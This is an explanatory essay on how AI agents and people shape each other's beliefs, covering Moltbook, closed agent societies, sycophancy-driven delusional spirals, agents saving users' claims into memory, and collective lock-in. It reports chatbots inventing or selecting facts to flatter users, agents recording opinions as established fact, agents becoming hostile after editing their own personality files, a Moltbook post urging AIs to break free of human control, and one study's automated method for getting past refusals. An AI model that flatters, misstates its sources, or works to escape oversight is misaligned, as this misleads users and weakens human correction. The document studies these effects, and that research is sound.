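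Averaging is also roughly right, because agents do move towards what others think. But they give extra weight to majorities and visible counts, which the basic opinion models leave out, and their shared biases can move their opinions outside the initial range. A person in such a group is more likely to be outnumbered than ignored. If software gave equal votes to one person and ten copies of the same model, the person would have only an eleventh of the total weight, even though the copies had no independent evidence.

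These conclusions could change with newer models. The debates about the ship used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the group experiments included models as recent as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. In the song experiment, the crowd influenced more capable models less, so results from older models may overstate how much human input a current agent needs to resist its peers.

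## Moltbook: a society of agents with few or hidden humans

In the laboratory groups, researchers chose which messages the agents read and usually ended the experiments after a few rounds. Moltbook is a public website where AI agents have been reading and answering each other since January 2026. People were behind much of the activity, so the site is better evidence about human input that nobody planned or measured than about agents without human input, although some researchers have treated it as a natural experiment on the latter.

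### How agents post

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, with code he had an AI assistant write. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as on the discussion site Reddit, and people may only watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how an agent takes part. Its owner sets it up with a file, SOUL.md, that describes its personality. Moltbook supplies a second file, SKILL.md, which suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its human with that day. The software wakes the agent at regular intervals of at least four hours, a cycle known as the "heartbeat". At each heartbeat, the agent reads the feed, decides whether to write anything and goes idle again.

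Owners can also tell their agents at any time what to post. In the site's first days, an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent. The same database showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

### The self-evolution trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of agents cannot continuously self-evolve, stay completely isolated from people and remain as safe as it began, all at the same time. The proof concerns models that retrain on their own output.

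They represent human standards by a distribution π*, which gives every possible text the probability it should have. Nearly all of this probability lies on a set of safe texts. If Pₜ is the distribution of the agents' output in round t, its distance from the standard is

D(π*‖Pₜ) = the sum of π*(z) · log(π*(z)/Pₜ(z)) over all texts z

In each round the agents produce N texts, possibly select among them, and retrain on the result. Isolation means that their next state depends only on their present one, with no further information from π*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

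I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here Θₜ stands for the parameters of all the agents, and I measures how much information they contain about the human standard. Wang and colleagues conclude that this information inevitably decays, but the inequality implies only that it can't grow. An isolated society that keeps an untouched copy of its original weights, for example, loses none of it.

To show an actual decline, the paper turns to sampling. If a kind of text has probability P, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. An answer that makes up one in a thousand outputs is missing from 37% of rounds with 1,000 samples. The paper then assumes that if neither a set of texts A nor anything similar appears in a round, its expected probability in the next round is at most

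(1 − η)Pₜ(A) + r

where η is between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder. This assumption, "locality of maintenance", does the real work. It is plausible for habits that a model loses without practice, but it does not follow from isolation. It also forces a decline only while Pₜ(A) is above r/η.

Even where the assumption holds, the output doesn't necessarily become harmful. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs are safe, and each round sets its output probabilities to the exact proportions in its last sample. Any text missing from a sample then never appears again. But gains and losses balance on average, so the expected share of safe output stays at 99%. Eventually the model produces only one text, which has a 99% chance of being safe.

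The distance D is infinite at that point because the model no longer produces the other texts that the standard requires. By this measure, narrow output is a loss of safety, just as harmful output is. The argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that the model loses breadth than for the claim that it becomes harmful.

The main theorem also assumes that the agents have already almost stopped producing something the standard requires, and its corollary describes what "typically" follows. Wang and colleagues have shown that an isolated society can't recover information it has lost, and how it might lose some, but not that it must lose any.

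### Twenty rounds in a closed society

Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems of agents based on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn higher scores. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory.

The researchers tested the agents from each round with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to get past refusals. They also asked 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the reinforcement-learning system, the harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and truthfulness fell. The memory system lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries passed on and reinforced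 errors. If so, the memory system's result would be more relevant to a self-curating agent.

Neither system had a counterpart that received outside input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of isolation from that of continued training. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) show why this matters. They trained one copy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on Moltbook posts and a second copy on the same amount of Reddit text. Before this training, the model chose the right answer to 36.6% of the TruthfulQA questions.

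| Training text | Light training | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Retraining on text from a site used by people lowered scores about as much as retraining on text from agents. A drop in score after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a lack of human input caused it. This comparison is less relevant to the memory system, whose agents mainly accumulated notes.

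Among the remedies Wang and colleagues propose, two bring in outside input. One is a checkpoint where fixed rules, or people reviewing a sample, remove bad text before the agents learn from it. The other is to occasionally mix "a small percentage" of real-world data into the agents' discussions. Wang and colleagues don't say what percentage would be enough, and they test neither remedy. Of the two, only the added data could restore views that the agents have stopped producing.

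Wang and colleagues also suggest making agents forget part of what they have stored, or returning them to an earlier safe version when they drift too far. Neither method uses new human input. If either works, even an isolated society can stay safe, though it would lose some of what it has learned.

### Telling people from heartbeats

Wang and colleagues call Moltbook a closed system and use stories from it to illustrate their theory. In one, an agent founded a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents joined without objecting. In another, an account named WinWard urged AI systems to break free of human control, and other agents applauded.

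Li's study casts doubt on both examples. WinWard was one of four accounts that produced 32% of all comments in the site's first ten days, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests coordinated scripts. The founding post of Crustafarianism came from an account with irregular posting times, which Li takes as a sign of human prompting.

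Li's method relies on the heartbeat, which should make an agent left to itself post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts can arrive at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too rarely to classify.

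The method can easily mistake an autonomous agent for a prompted one, because an agent may check the site on schedule but post only when it finds something to say. If it posts after a random half of its checks, its value is 0.71, in the uncertain range. It counts as autonomous only if it posts after more than three quarters of its checks.

The site's shutdown after the security breach causes a similar error. Li says it lasted 44 hours, and the published procedure keeps that gap because it removes only intervals shorter than a second. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for twelve days, except during the shutdown, would score just above 1 and count as human-influenced. The share of autonomous agents was very different when Li used shorter periods.

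| Period in 2026 | Agents classed as autonomous |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 2 | 9.2% |
| February 3 to 6 | 47.9% |
| February 7 to 10 | 39.3% |
| All fourteen days | 15.3% |

The method can also miss human influence. A person can schedule prompts at even intervals, or write "promote this coin" into the personality file once and let the agent act on it at each heartbeat. The method detects when someone intervened but provides little evidence of whose ideas the agent expresses.

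Li checked the classification against promotional wording and details of the owners' accounts, and neither agreed with it. Both had agreed in a version Li released five days earlier, which used fewer days of data and a lower threshold of three posts.

That leaves the restart as the main validation. The site had reset every agent's access key, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but that figure matches the classification in the paper's earlier version. The overall figure in the later version is 54.8%. Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and reconnect them. In another, they needed no manual work and resumed before the people did.

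### Where the viral stories came from

Li traced six themes that had made headlines to their first posts and concluded that people were overwhelmingly responsible for them. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account in the uncertain range. Li still attributed this theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart, though interest could also have faded on its own. Talk of "my human" followed the suggestions in SKILL.md, and the origin of the supposed secret languages remained unclear.

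None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only four of the first authors had posted enough to classify. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous agents about half the time.

Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents running on computers that their owners switch off at night would show the same pattern. People were almost certainly heavily involved, but the 54.8% figure does not reliably measure how much.

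Zhang and colleagues' counts also make the alarming stories look less typical. They found 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones. Of the replies to posts classed as attacks, 7.5% were warnings or reports, and 4.9% went along with the attack. The most popular post had 730,718 votes, far more than the 27,269 agents in the data, so scripts probably cast many of the votes.

### Much posting, little influence

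In nine days, those 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The first comment typically arrived within 16 seconds, but few conversations followed. Most comments (88.8%) replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Among pairs of agents in which one had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a reciprocity rate of 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on platforms for people, and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions under their posts.

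An agent can read a post and change its notes without replying, so a low reply rate doesn't rule out influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for influence more directly by comparing the content of posts over time. The average content soon settled, while individual posts remained as varied as before. Agents barely adapted to votes or to the agents they interacted with.

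If agents hardly affect one another, groups cannot begin to merge or split as they do in the opinion models. The lasting variety is also evidence against a society of agents quickly collapsing into an echo chamber. However, the comparison relied on similarity of meaning, which captures topics better than disagreements, so beliefs could have drifted undetected.

Even an apparent influence would be hard to interpret. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), a later study of the site, notes that posts can resemble each other simply because agents wrote them at the same time.

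The number of active agents peaked at 33,790 on February 11, then declined steadily, according to *Form Without Function*. Moltbook added a puzzle that software solves faster than people, which makes it harder to post by hand, but people can still tell an agent what to write. Meta bought the site in March, and it is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

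### Human input without an anchor

The outside share p measures what goes into an agent, so it differs from the share of human-influenced accounts. Suppose an owner prompts an agent twice a day, and the agent reads 100 posts by other agents each day. Li's method might class the agent as human-influenced, although the owner supplied only about 2% of its input. An agent classed as autonomous might read mostly posts that people had prompted. Nobody has measured p for any agent on Moltbook.

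Much of the human input was also not independent. Zhang and colleagues found that one operation had posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names, so a single operator could appear to be many separate participants.

Most of these people were also not trying to correct anyone. After the restart, the share of promotional posts rose from 20% to 28%, so owners with something to sell seem to have reconnected fastest. When no one selects the people who give input, it may come mainly from those who gain by steering the agents.

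The agents' personality files may have been the closest thing to an anchor. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its SOUL.md file and hardly at all on social feedback. In terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each owner would have given an agent its own fixed point of reference, which could explain why the posts stayed varied. The files preserve differences between agents, but an agent can't learn from its file that it is wrong. The files aren't always fixed either, because some agents have permission to edit theirs. The same paper mentions cases in which these agents' personalities drifted and they became hostile.

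## One person and one chatbot: when the human is drawn along

On Moltbook, people steered their agents, often for their own ends, but agents can also influence people. A user who talks to an agent for weeks hears the evidence the agent selects and may come to believe what is already in its notes. The user then still writes to the agent but no longer gives it an independent view, a loss that can be called "capture".

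Language models tend to agree with users' stated views, which researchers call sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, attribute it to training on human ratings, because people often prefer agreeable answers. They asked whether sycophancy could explain "delusional spiralling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people very confident of outlandish beliefs. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases. In one, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

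### An ideal reasoner and an agreeable bot

In the model, a user wonders about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. Each round, she starts by stating an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The bot then privately draws two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it otherwise. It reports one fact, real or invented, and the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

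The sycophancy rate π is the probability that the bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The bot doesn't try to convince her of anything in particular and need not know the truth. A "catastrophic delusional spiral" occurs if she becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds.

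Suppose the user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, and believes that the bot always reports at random. A report of danger then multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5.

| Reports of danger minus reports of safety | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
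| 8 | 96% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

She happens to open with a doubt about the flu shot, and the bot reports an allergic reaction, which brings q, her belief that vaccines are dangerous, to 60%. She is now more likely to voice a doubt again, so the bot is more likely to support it. With π = 0.5, the next report points to danger with probability 0.2 + 0.5q, which equals one half when q is 60%. Below 60% she tends to learn the truth, and above it she tends to spiral, so a single bad report at the start is enough to bring her to the tipping point.

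With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% of users spiral, all because of bad luck with the facts. The model's rules imply a rate of about 30% at π = 0.5, about 45% at π = 0.8, and 50% at π = 1, where the replies contain no information and chance decides which side the user ends up on. Even π = 0.1 raised the rate detectably. Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements that put π at 50% to 70% for leading models, and treat this range as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

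They also simulated a bot that invents facts at random rather than to please the user. It caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero, because its inventions did not follow her opinions.

### True statements and warned users

One remedy is to stop the bot from inventing facts, so that it can only choose whichever of its two true facts suits the user better. At least one of the two points to danger 64% of the time, so the bot has nothing to support a doubt with the other 36% of the time. Under the model's rules, a bot that always chooses this way misleads at most about 15% of users, compared with 50% for one that invents facts. At π = 0.1, the simulated rate was still detectably higher than for an impartial bot.

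This protection depends on the bot having few facts to choose from. With five facts per round instead of two, it would find one that points to danger in 92% of rounds. An agent with web search has far more than five, so requiring it to cite real sources may help less than the simulation suggests.

The other remedy is to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates that rate, π, as the conversation goes on. This helps because she then gives less weight to reports that agree with her. Suppose she knew that π was 0.5. After voicing a doubt, she would expect a report of danger 80% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 70% of the time if they were safe. Such a report would multiply her odds by only 1.14, and she would need 35 in a row to reach 99%. A report that contradicts her would still shift her odds as much as if the bot were never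 sycophantic, because a sycophantic reply never contradicts her.

Warned users spiralled far less often than unwarned users. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled more often than they did with an impartial bot. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any value of π.

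Some of the remaining risk is unavoidable. An ideal reasoner who starts at even odds and understands how the bot works will reach 99% confidence in the false answer at most once in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. Warnings therefore look very effective in the model, but real people may not use them as an ideal reasoner would. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both kept spiralling.

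With both remedies together, the rate was still detectably above the impartial level when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful bot was more effective against warned users than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than inventing false ones. A person who only checks that an agent's citations are accurate could therefore miss the problem.

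### Certainty without discovery

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a milder form of sycophancy. Its chatbot produces evidence as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, but doesn't choose the most flattering item. Suppose many users are 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. They hear a report of danger 52% of the time, which moves them to 69%, and a report of safety 48% of the time, which moves them to 50%. The average is still 60%. As the conversations continue, the group as a whole learns nothing, even though each user becomes more certain of one answer or the other.

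The paper tests this with a variant of Wason's number puzzle. The researchers divided 557 online participants among five versions of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1-Chat. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and tried to find the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then did the same after each of two more sequences from the chatbot.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
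|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not given |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. Most participants were wrong, so the random group's large loss of confidence was an improvement.

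Random sequences also worked about twice as well as sequences chosen to contradict the participant. This may be because a contradicting sequence such as 2, 8, 14 still rises in equal steps, so it rules out "up by two" but not similar guesses. Random even numbers can violate several assumptions at once, including unstated ones. This supports giving a self-curating agent some material chosen without regard to its beliefs, rather than only counter-arguments to its stated beliefs.

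The evidence has limits. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence was far too large for that. Participants in the random group were the most likely to drop out before the final confidence rating. The puzzle had low stakes, and the study took about five minutes.

### How influence lasts in real conversations

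*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed existing chat logs, because researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions. Nineteen people, most of whom had used GPT-4o or an unknown model, donated 390,447 messages. A language model checked each message and labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then estimated how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones. The person's messages had a strong effect on the chatbot's that halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first and took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, halving in 2.5 turns, and was the largest on average over the conversations. It roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

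A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the person fit the logs clearly worse than one that included it. Something outside the chat could have affected both, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the person. The sample also came largely from people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so it can't show how common such spirals are.

Newer models may resist better. The news site 404 Media describes a test of five chatbots in which the safer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as a conversation with an apparently deluded user went on.

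### From a user's remark to the agent's memory

A chatbot without memory keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, but an agent can write the user's claim into its notes and start the next session from it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this persistent sycophancy in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They measured it by running 1,600 tasks on sixteen models in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent.

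In one task, a user says over five turns that people should never throw things away and should catalogue everything, a method the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The researchers then wipe the conversation but keep the agent's notes. In a new session, someone asks for a guide to help clients tidy a cluttered room, and the agent recommends Sentimental Archiving.

Another language model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim. On average, they relied on it in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Agents may tend to save claims they would have favoured anyway, which would exaggerate the difference. But the difference was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

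The agent often changed the claim when saving it. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. In a later session, the agent then can't tell one person's opinion from something it has established itself.

OpenClaw agents saved 77% of claims phrased as a procedure for future tasks but only 7% of those phrased as a personal opinion. An expert who phrases a correction as an opinion may therefore have less lasting influence than a user who states a rule. Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects, where reliance rose from 17.8% to 43.4%.

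Newer models relied on the claims much less overall. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 relied on them in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15.2%. But for the newest models from four companies, saving a claim still raised reliance from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Mao and colleagues tried several corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often its answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Correction after the first conversation | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
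|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct its notes | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats all its notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

A user who recovers from a false belief and says so therefore does little to stop the agent from relying on it. Treating all notes as unverified worked best, but it would presumably also weaken the effect of accurate human corrections. Strongly instructing the agent beforehand not to save such claims lowered reliance to about the level in runs where it had saved nothing.

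Stored information about users may also make an agent more agreeable in general. The MIT laboratory LIDS reports that a condensed user profile in memory increased agreeableness more than other kinds of context did. An agent with such a profile could then be more likely to accept the user's next claim.

### People trust assistants that agree with them

Users can also filter what a chatbot tells them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in Britain discussed a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side. Participants found it more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when its assigned side matched their opinion.

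Yet their opinions changed more after they talked to a model that disagreed. Part of the difference may be statistical, since people who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. Even so, there is no sign that people ignored the opposing assistant. The language models that Geng and colleagues tested also shifted more after reading texts that opposed their leaning.

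Trust probably matters more when people can choose whom to consult. Participants in this experiment could not switch assistants. In ordinary use, someone who trusts an agreeable agent more may return to it and stop asking anyone else. The agent's input then comes from people who already agree with it.

### What a second person changes

These results show that a user is poorly placed to keep an agent's beliefs from drifting on a topic the two have discussed at length, but they don't show the same for people outside the conversation. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model hears only the bot, so the model can be extended to test the effect of adding another source.

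Suppose a second person, who has gathered evidence independently, supplies a share p of the reports the user hears, each one a random true fact. The user is already convinced that vaccines are dangerous, still takes every report at face value, and always voices her doubt. Her belief stops growing when sycophantic replies make up one sixth of all reports, or five twelfths if the bot can only choose between two true facts. To bring her back towards the truth, the second person must supply more than the following share.

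| Sycophancy rate π | Share needed if the bot invents facts | Share needed if it only selects them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | none |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 58% |

These shares are far higher than most of those for the caffeine agent because the bot's bias is much stronger. If the user trusts the bot more and gives the second person's reports half the weight, the 67% rises to 80%.

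A user needs less independent input if it starts early. At π = 0.5, a second person who supplies half the reports from the start moves the tipping point from a 60% belief in the false answer to 80%, so a few unlucky reports are much less likely to start a spiral. A user who knows how sycophantic the bot is needs the least input. When every reply is sycophantic, she learns to ignore the bot, and any steady supply of independent evidence will eventually lead her to the truth.

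The second person has to bring evidence of their own. In Konigsberg's extension of the model, after talking to the bot, the user talks to a friend for ten rounds, and the friend knows only what the user says. If the bot was always sycophantic, the friend's average belief in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower than if the bot had been impartial. If the bot could only select true facts, the loss is 1.6 points. Such a friend adds no new information, so an agent that counted the user and the friend as separate witnesses would be overconfident.

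Warned users lowered the friend's belief almost as much, by 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that they pass on a subtle bias. But at least when the bot is always sycophantic, a simpler explanation for much of this loss is that the warned user has little truth to pass on, not that she spreads a falsehood. She has learned to ignore her bot, so her belief is still near 50%, while the user she is compared with has learned the truth from an impartial bot.

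Outsiders are also more likely than a chatbot to disagree. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. But outsiders may have formed their views with the help of similar agents, which would put their independence in doubt too.

The extended model describes how the second person affects the user. Its bot has no beliefs of its own, so the model cannot show how an agent would respond to direct reports from outsiders. A sycophantic agent might give its own user more weight than a better-informed stranger. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to measure this by comparing how far a language model changes its view when the same information is presented as neutral evidence, as a third party's view, or as the user's view.

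An operator with only one user can keep some of that user's input independent by recording the user's view before the agent first replies. Once they have discussed a question, the user's agreement is weak evidence that the agent is right, because the agent helped shape the user's view.

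## When a whole population of human sources is influenced

The second person in the extended chatbot model could correct the user because that person had gathered evidence independently. If most people consult similar agents, someone with independent evidence is harder to find, and the human opinion that is meant to keep the agent's beliefs from drifting is also changing.

### An anchor that moves

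Suppose that the people who supply the caffeine agent's human input also read what it writes. In each cycle, their average opinion h moves a fraction c of the way towards the agent's belief x. Their own experience and other evidence also move it a fraction g of the way towards the truth θ:

h(t+1) = h(t) + c[x(t) − h(t)] + g[θ − h(t)]

The agent updates as before, with a human share p and a bias δ, so it still comes to rest at a distance D = (1 − p)δ/p from the people. But the people now come to rest cD/g away from the truth, where the two pulls on them balance. The agent's total error is therefore

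x − θ = D(1 + c/g)

With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, D is 0.04, which would be the whole error if the people were right and never changed their views. With illustrative values of c = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the error triples to 0.12, and the people are wrong by 0.08. This larger error takes 18 cycles to reach half its final size, instead of 4. Reducing it to 0.04 would require raising the human share from 20% to 43%.

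If the people have no contact with the truth (g = 0), nothing stops the drift. The agent and the people move together by about 0.0027 per cycle, or more than a quarter of the scale in 100 cycles. The gap between them stays at 0.027, less than the 0.04 gap when the people never move. An operator who compared the agent with its human sources would see nothing wrong and might even think the agent had improved.

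The agent may not influence everyone. Suppose the people it doesn't influence supply a quarter of the human input and are right on average, while everyone else ends up agreeing with the agent. Only that quarter still corrects the agent, so the agent's error is four times D, or 0.16.

### A hundred people who count as five

A shared influence also makes people's errors more alike. If n people's errors are equally large on average and every pair has a correlation of r, the average of their answers is only as reliable as the average of

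n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With r = 0.2, 100 people count as about 4.8. A thousand count as 4.98, and no number of people can count as more than 5.

Disagreement within the group does not reveal the error that people share. Suppose each of 100 people is typically off by 0.15, and part of that error is shared. A statistician who assumed that the people were independent would estimate from the spread of their answers that their average is typically off by about 0.013. The average is actually off by typically 0.068, about five times as much, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that people don't share.

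### Evidence counted twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a population can become confident of the same false belief. In its mathematical model, many users and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user takes a noisy measurement. The language model combines the users' beliefs and sends the result to everyone, and each user combines that result with their own measurements.

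The users mistakenly treat the language model's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their beliefs. They count those beliefs twice, the language model learns the result, and the users count them again in the next round.

Qiu and colleagues prove that whether a language model and its users converge to the truth depends on how much they trust each other. A trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it as a tenth. Multiply the number of users by the model's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the model. If the product is at most 1, everyone converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the probability that anyone does is zero. With 100 users, the product is above 1 when both trusts are slightly above 0.1.

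The threshold depends on how fast confidence grows. New measurements add the same amount of confidence in every round, while recycled confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ every two rounds, the time it takes to pass from the users to the language model and back. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, that factor is about 4. After ten rounds, the earliest evidence counts about a thousand times as much as it should, and new measurements hardly matter.

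The resulting belief may be only slightly false. Under the paper's update rules, those 100 users would settle on an average as precise as one taken from about 330 measurements, so its typical error would be about 5% of a single measurement's. The greater danger is that new evidence could no longer correct the group if the truth changed later or if the early measurements shared a bias. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

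They then simulated 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1-nano. The simulated people started with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same language model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

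One of these groups began with an average close to 0.5, so plain averaging would have kept it there. Its move to 0.9 probably came from a steady bias in how the language model summarised or revised opinions, like the caffeine agent's bias.

Real people might behave differently. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments and then updated their opinions. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

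### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They removed conversations that looked automated and measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

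They also looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. When they followed the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on a release date suggests that the release caused it. But a new version may also refuse different requests, suit different tasks or attract different users, and any of these could narrow what people write about. The feedback loop requires the new version to have absorbed users' earlier beliefs and passed them back, and the researchers observed neither step. People can also mention fewer concepts without changing their beliefs. The researchers call their evidence early-stage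 and say that they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

### Narrower opinions without any bias

A platform can make people's opinions more alike without favouring any side. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, analyse a platform that predicts each person's opinion and recommends content to match. Each person starts a round with a mix of their innate opinion (weight 1 − β) and the platform's prediction (weight β). People then discuss the topic according to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, and the platform retrains on the opinions they express.

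If everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally open to influence, the average opinion never changes, but the variance falls as β rises. In a large group where everyone talks to everyone and gives the others' opinions half the weight, discussion alone leaves 25% of the original variance. With β = 0.5, 11% is left, and with β = 0.9, less than 1% is left. As β approaches 1, the group reaches consensus. People still return to their starting opinion during each discussion, but that opinion then comes almost entirely from the platform.

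People in an influenced population could still correct an agent's error if they were right on average to begin with, but they could no longer restore the range of views the agent has lost.

Personalised feedback may slow this narrowing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing with AI help. In the model, personalised feedback preserved the most variety in the long run, and feedback shared by all writers preserved the least. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Many small echo chambers are still better for an agent that hears from many users, because their errors are less correlated.

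### When AI edits what people write

An AI system can also change the opinions people express to each other when it drafts or edits their messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Although instructed to preserve the writer's meaning, all nine models introduced directional biases. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism.

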